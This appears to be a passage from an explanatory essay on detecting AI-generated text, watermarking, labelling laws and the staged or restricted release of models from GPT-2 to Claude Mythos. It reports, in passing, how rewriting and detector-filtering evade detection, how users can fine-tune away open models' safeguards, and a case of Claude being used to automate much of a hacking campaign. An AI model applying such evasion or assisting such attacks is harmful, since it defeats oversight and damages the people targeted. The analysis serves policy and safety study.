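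Free detectors can still be very inaccurate. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 public detectors on manuscripts that non-native-speaking researchers had written before ChatGPT. The share of manuscripts flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors, and the RoBERTa detector flagged 93%. Professional editing by native speakers raised the rate for some detectors and lowered it for others. The study has no native writers for comparison, so it can't measure bias, and one author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts. Still, a teacher who picks a free detector at random might well get one that flags nearly everyone.

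Light editing by a chat model is now a more common source of unfair, or at least disputed, accusations. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged none of the originals, but after a model lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether these flags are errors depends on the rules. If a journal allows help with grammar but acts on such flags, it punishes authors for something it permits, and authors who write in a second language have the most reason to seek that help.

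### Limits that better engineering may not remove

Rewriting weakens every detection method, though by varying amounts, because it replaces the words used as evidence. When Jabarian and Imas put generated passages through a commercial rewriting tool, GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, more than 96% of the reworked texts passed both detectors. Rewriting also makes watermarks harder to detect. If it reduced the favoured tokens in the 200-token example from 140 to 115, z would fall from 5.7 to 2.1.

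Short texts contain little evidence of whether they were generated. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged up to 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews, and Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short. This limits the use of both detectors on reviews and comments.

Watermarks depend on the developer's cooperation. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can use a program that doesn't add them, and a company can't add one to text its model has already produced.

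There is also a mathematical limit. Let D be the total variation distance between human and generated text, which is 0 if the two have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. With equal numbers of each, the best possible detector is right with probability

(1 + D) ÷ 2

If D, the statistical distance between human and generated text, is 0.2, no detector can exceed 60% accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues anticipated this limit in 2019, warning that detectors which rely on content would fail if generators came to match human text exactly. Chat models do not match it, because their further training gives them a recognisable style that GPT-2 lacked. Detectors work as well as they do in 2026 largely because of that style, and Epoch AI's imitation test shows how detection changes when a prompt removes some of it. A watermark gets around the limit by adding a difference that only someone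 with the key can measure.

### Counting generated texts without identifying them

One can estimate how many texts in a large collection are generated without knowing which ones they are. In the example of 10,000 reviews, the detector flagged 950, or 9.5%. If its error rates are known, the true share is

(share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-positive rate) = (0.095 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 − 0.05) = 5%

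This gives exactly the right count of 500 generated reviews, even though half of the individual flags are wrong. The total number of errors can be predicted without knowing which flags are wrong, just as an insurer can predict the number of house fires without knowing which houses will burn.

A detector that misses most generated text can still help investigators if it rarely flags human writing. In 2019, researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that Grover flagged only a small share of the text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, but hardly ever flagged human writing. They noted that even one or two flags per hundred posts would be reason to suspect a whole network. With a false-positive rate of one in 5,000, 1,000 human-written posts would produce an average of 0.2 flags, so 15 flags would be very hard to explain by chance.

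The weakness of detectors is that their error rates can change with the next model. In *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2024) instead looked for words that had suddenly become more common in biomedical abstracts, much as epidemiologists count excess deaths. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as its earlier trend predicted. From a group of such words, they concluded that language models had processed at least 10% of that year's abstracts.

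That was a minimum, because a model doesn't use the chosen words in every text. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, refined the method. Let q be the share of abstracts that contain a marker word and p the share expected without language models. Even if every model-assisted abstract contained the word, the assisted share would have to be at least

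(q − p) ÷ (1 − p)

In December 2025, the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%, so at least 25% of abstracts (0.17 ÷ 0.67) were assisted. Holzwarth and colleagues then used groups of words large enough that nearly every assisted text should contain at least one word from the group, which brings the minimum close to the true share. They estimate that 31% of abstracts were assisted in 2024 and 53% in 2025. For full papers, which count as assisted if any section was, the estimate reaches 89% in December 2025.

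These estimates assume that people's own vocabulary would have continued on its old trend. Some scientists have probably picked up words from chat models and others now avoid those words, so the estimates become less certain each year. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), a similar study, gives 41.9% for 2025 and 72.1% for 2026.

The best figures for newspapers come from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025), which ran the detector Pangram on about 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as generated and 3.9% as mixed. The combined share was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Pangram's developers were among the researchers, but false positives are unlikely to explain the result, because even a rate of one in 1,000 would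 account for fewer than 200 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles.

These shares measure any use of a model, whether or not it is misuse. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 72% of 2025 papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers had help from a model, compared with 37% from English-speaking countries. Much of that help is presumably translation and correction. Secrecy is the more obvious problem in the newspapers, where only seven of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

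### Laws that require marking

Some governments now require developers to mark what their systems generate, so readers would have to guess much less often. In the European Union, providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. The law exempts tools that only help with standard editing. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice in June to help companies comply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text, and that experts reject the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse.

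Since 1 September 2025, China has required a visible label on generated text that might mislead the public and a hidden label in the metadata of generated files. Platforms must check for these labels, and the rules forbid people to remove them maliciously. But copying a paragraph into a comment box doesn't copy the metadata.

California's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to providers with more than a million monthly users. It requires them to put hidden marks in generated images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for detecting those marks. It does not cover generated text, such as product reviews.

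## What withholding or restricting a model achieves

Detectors, watermarks and labelling laws take time to prepare. The fifth premise, that the benefits of withholding GPT-2 outweighed its drawbacks, therefore depends on how much time withholding it gained. That in turn depends on how soon somebody else could publish an equivalent model.

### How quickly others matched GPT-2

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published a model of the same size in August 2019, six months after OpenAI's announcement. Neither had worked on language models before, according to *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues. Google donated the computing, which the students valued at about $50,000, the same sum Howard had estimated in February. The students rebuilt the training data from pages that Reddit users had upvoted, and their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's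 on most tests.

OpenAI's paper gave few details about how it had cleaned its data, and Gokaslan and Cohen could not get answers from the company. They adapted the published code for Grover, another group's news-writing model, and kept most of its settings. The length of OpenAI's delay therefore depended partly on what that group had chosen to publish.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, thought he had replicated the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 two months earlier. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) reports spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. Google again donated the main hardware, without asking him for formal qualifications. He planned to release the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

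His model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2, as these perplexities from Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) show (lower is better).

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

The smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, had a perplexity of 35.13 on LAMBADA. Leahy's model did far worse, though it had about twelve times as many parameters. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, and he blamed differences in his training setup. He missed the problem in his first evaluation because he had let test data mix with the training data.

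Leahy decided not to release the model. He thought somebody might still save computing time by starting from it. He had also come to accept the case for caution, which a release would have undermined.

The Brown students Gokaslan and Cohen concluded from their own success that an "overwhelming number of interested parties could replicate GPT-2". Leahy's experience suggests this claim was too strong. He had the paper, the hardware and the determination, but he still failed on details the paper left out. Gokaslan and Cohen may well have avoided the same trouble because they had Grover's working code.

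### What six months bought

In August OpenAI also released its second-largest version, whose news stories readers found almost as credible as the full model's. Anybody could then download a close substitute from OpenAI or a near copy from Brown, and in September Salesforce published CTRL, which was slightly larger than the full model. Withholding the full model for the last two months or so can have achieved very little. The useful delay was about six months for people who needed a finished model, and probably shorter for a well-funded group.

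OpenAI used the time for research partnerships and work on detection. Solaiman and colleagues report that it also talked to companies that disinformation campaigns might target, to activists and to members of the US Congress. Some other developers became more cautious too. Hugging Face kept some of its internal models private, and Salesforce tried a review process, based on work by the Partnership on AI, before publishing CTRL.

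OpenAI mostly could not find out how far other groups had got in replicating its model, because laboratories keep unpublished work private. It therefore chose release dates without knowing the main factor that determined how useful a delay would be.

There is little evidence that the delay prevented much harm, since OpenAI's monitoring had found people discussing misuse but hardly anyone attempting it. The best defensive work did not depend on secrecy either, since OpenAI could have published the samples that detectors needed alongside the model. The delay also did little damage, mainly slowing research outside the partner groups for some months. For GPT-2, these direct effects count roughly equally for and against the fifth premise, and the stronger argument for the delay is that it gave the field practice.

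Any delay gained by withholding a model also gets cheaper to overcome. *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* (Willison, 2024) describes a recipe for retraining the smallest GPT-2 in that time and at that price on a single server with eight GPUs.

### When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Gokaslan and Cohen defended releasing their copy on security grounds, arguing that large language models are the best tool for countering generated text. Grover's developers had said much the same. Richard Socher, Salesforce's chief scientist, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published CTRL, he wrote that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

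These arguments came from computer security. Gokaslan pointed out in an interview that researchers in that field often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether the comparison with computer security holds.

They start with the attackers. Publication helps an attacker who could not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and who is able to use it. An expert team may not need the publication, and a complete beginner may be unable to do anything with it, so the largest benefit goes to people in between. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". It differs for each part of a release:

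- A new scientific idea mostly helps strong research groups that had narrowly missed it.
- Code helps weaker programmers, who could not have written it from the paper.
- Trained parameters help people who can run a model but can't afford to train one.

To benefit, defenders need the same two conditions, plus a fix that works and is easy to distribute. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it over the internet. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system by hand, so locksmiths called him irresponsible.

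Generated text is more like the locks than the software, because it exploits people's habit of assuming that a person wrote fluent text, and an update can't fix that habit. A detector may help, but attackers can also use it to filter their output. Grover's developers found that when they discarded every story their detector caught, the remaining stories were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse more often than publishing software flaws does.

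Their theory describes part of the GPT-2 case well. OpenAI published the idea but withheld the parameters, and withholding them mattered most to people who could program but could not spend $50,000 on training. The theory was also right about defence, since brief training hardly improved readers' ability to spot generated text and the detectors for GPT-2 soon went out of date. But a developer cannot use the theory to work out how many people in the Goldilocks zone want to do harm, and in 2019 very few of them seem to have tried.

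Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the argument that withholding is pointless because another group will soon publish. They want each researcher to ask which decision he or she would like the whole field to make. As an invented example, suppose five other groups could each publish an equivalent model within six months, and each has a 30% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, there is a 17% chance (0.7⁵) that all five hold back, so a sixth group has little reason to withhold its own model. If a shared norm cut each group's chance of publishing to 5%, all five would hold back 77% of the time, and the sixth group's restraint would usually keep such a model unpublished for those six months.

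That is a good argument for having a norm, but it helps a laboratory less when no norm exists, because that laboratory bears the disadvantages of waiting and the public gets the model anyway. The argument also makes Leahy's decision easier to understand. Withholding a poor copy protected nobody, but it supported the practice of stopping to ask before releasing a model.

### Between closed and open

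Much of the 2019 debate treated release as a choice between publishing the model and keeping it secret. Irene Solaiman, who led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and later moved to Hugging Face, distinguishes six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), including options between those two.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Read about the model, at most | DeepMind's Gopher |
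| Staged | Get more of the model over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Use it through the developer's own interface | ChatGPT |
| Cloud or API | Connect their own software to the developer's servers | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run and alter the parameters themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Also inspect the training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

More open releases allow more research and outside scrutiny but give the developer less control. Staged release differs from the other items on the list because it moves a model from closed to downloadable in steps, and OpenAI could not reverse any step.

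Another option on the list, which OpenAI did not offer the public in February 2019, was to keep the parameters on its own servers and let people send in prompts. Students could then have tested the full model, and OpenAI could have watched for abuse and cut off abusers. But OpenAI would have had to run and police the service, and researchers who wanted to examine the parameters would still have had to wait.

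OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 in 2020. Customers had to apply, and the company could see their requests, limit how much they generated and close their accounts. OpenAI could make many smaller decisions about access and change them later, rather than decide once whether to release the model. It could also charge for access, so the restrictions now served its commercial interest as well as caution. Solaiman finds that developers of large models became more closed after GPT-2's staged release, while most language models with fewer than six billion parameters remained relatively open.

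Chat models added another control by refusing some requests. Refusals work best when a request reveals its purpose, as when ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi. They work less well against fake reviews, because a request for a four-star kettle review looks the same whether or not the user owns the kettle.

A refusal also achieves little when the user has an alternative. The organisation behind the Takaichi campaign, for example, had open-weight models on its own machines.

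### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the right measure of an open model's danger is its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with closed models, web search or older tools. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
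2. Describe how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show what open models add, given those harms and defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They applied these steps to seven published studies and found six of them incomplete. The disinformation study was Musser's cost analysis, which they thought left out existing defences and gave no evidence of marginal risk. They add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't show by itself that open models have made society less safe.

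OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 would have done badly on this test. OpenAI named the threats and admitted uncertainty, but said little about how much disinformation already cost or how platforms fought it. Its report with the final release covered the likely attackers and existing defences in much more detail. The delay therefore produced the kind of risk assessment that the EFF had complained was missing, and this assessment favoured release.

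The marginal risk of releasing a model depends heavily on what people could use instead. In February 2019, the alternatives to GPT-2 were paying writers or using cruder software. By November, the Brown students' copy was available, so the marginal risk of releasing the full model had fallen close to zero, although the model had not changed. By this measure, the first group to publish is responsible for nearly all the added risk, and later groups can claim to add none.

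Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. OpenAI, for example, largely did not foresee that users would use GPT-3 for medical spam and racist role-play.

Conclusions about marginal risk can also go out of date. In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws. That may have been correct at the time, but by 2026 a group was using Claude to automate most of a hacking campaign. Claude is a closed model, so the case doesn't settle how much risk open models add, but it shows how quickly models' hacking ability had grown.

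### Copies that nobody can recall

In June 2022, Yannic Kilcher, who makes YouTube videos about machine-learning research, presented a model called GPT-4chan. He had fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a 4chan forum notorious for racism, and bots running the result had posted on the same forum about 15,000 times in a day. Hugging Face, which had hosted GPT-4chan, disabled downloads but could not retrieve the copies people already had.

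This was close to the abuse that OpenAI had feared in 2019. Kilcher was in the Goldilocks zone because he could fine-tune a model but would have struggled to pay for training GPT-J from scratch. A company monitoring its own service could have stopped him. The bots added little risk because the forum was already full of such posts, but they could have done more damage somewhere that people did not expect abuse. Forum users became suspicious largely because an account was posting day and night from the Seychelles, rather than because of the quality of its writing.

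Developers have also lost control of models through leaks. In early 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence, and somebody soon leaked the parameters. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before publishing the parameters, but the parameters leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

As of late 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, helped write a guide to their risks, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The guide accepts that release is irreversible and that users can fine-tune away a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them accidentally. One person can also remove the safeguards and pass the altered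 model to thousands of others.

Z.AI has an interest in continuing to publish models, which makes these admissions more credible. Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before an open release, because they can't add controls afterwards. They also list benefits of open models that closed models can't fully match, such as keeping sensitive data on the user's own computer and letting outsiders check a developer's claims.

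The largest open-weight models need so much computing power that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced groups. This reduces the risk somewhat in hacking and biology, where the strongest models matter most. It makes hardly any difference to deceptive writing, because small models can already write tailored phishing emails and persuasive messages. Anyone who wants fake reviews can use a model that has been public for years, so restricting the newest one will do little to stop them.

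### How persuasion left OpenAI's list

The first version of OpenAI's safety policy for its strongest models, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, still listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats.

In April 2025, OpenAI removed it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. To qualify, a risk must meet five criteria:

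- There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- The harm is new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way, on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. It would instead rely on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of influence operations.

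The evidence on generated propaganda partly supports OpenAI. State agencies were running large covert campaigns well before 2021, and GPT-3's articles were about as persuasive as theirs, so it is hard to call the harm new. It is also hard to trace thousands of deaths to a set of persuasive posts. But these criteria exclude damage that builds up slowly, such as a loss of trust in what people read, however serious it becomes.

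Experts interviewed for *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said that it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology worried that companies might drop a risk just as their models approached it. A safety researcher who asked not to be named thought OpenAI's approach was reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than help with a biological attack.

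Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI also left persuasion off its second list, which covers risks that did not meet all five criteria but needed more research. If persuasion is too hard to measure, that seems a reason to study it. OpenAI's rules and investigations apply only to people who use its services, and in August 2025 the company published open-weight models, which people can run without using those services.

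The new policy also gave marginal risk a formal role. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". The conditions make such a race less likely, but Shevlane and Dafoe had advised researchers against reasoning from marginal risk, because every developer can do so at once.

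Persuasion has since returned to some companies' policies under another name. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September, and Tse and colleagues treat it as one of the areas that need absolute limits. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers it, alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes this document as focused on "specific regulatory obligations", so regulators seem to have brought back a subject the company had chosen to drop.

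### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

The best-known restricted models of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Mythos series, and the reasons for restricting them have little to do with deceptive prose. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

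Kapoor and colleagues point out that searching code for flaws is not necessarily misuse, since people who repair software do it too. When a request looks the same from an attacker and a defender, refusals alone cannot solve the problem, but a developer can restrict access by checking who is asking.

Delaying a model's general release is also more useful in cybersecurity than it was for GPT-2. Defenders who get a strong model first can patch software flaws before attackers have the same tool, but there is no similar way to fix the public's belief in false news. Delay helps less in biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop than a software update and some viruses still have none. Restriction in biology therefore has to work mainly by keeping the ability away from people who would misuse it.

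Critics suspected that withholding GPT-2 was a publicity stunt, and a sceptic can suspect the same of Mythos, since a company that calls its product too powerful for general use is also advertising it. Sceptics can also cite Jack Clark's later remarks, quoted by Willison, on how hard it is to predict when a risk will arise.

Mythos is harder to dismiss as hype because outsiders have tested what it can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small test network. That network was weakly defended, so the result doesn't show what the model could do against a well-protected company. But the test still directly measured the ability that Anthropic restricts, whereas OpenAI's evidence in February 2019 was some impressive samples and a forecast.

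Some critics complained in 2019 that withholding a model mostly hurts people with the fewest resources, and that complaint is stronger now. An established security company can apply for access to Mythos, but a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may have just as many flaws to fix and no organisation to apply through.
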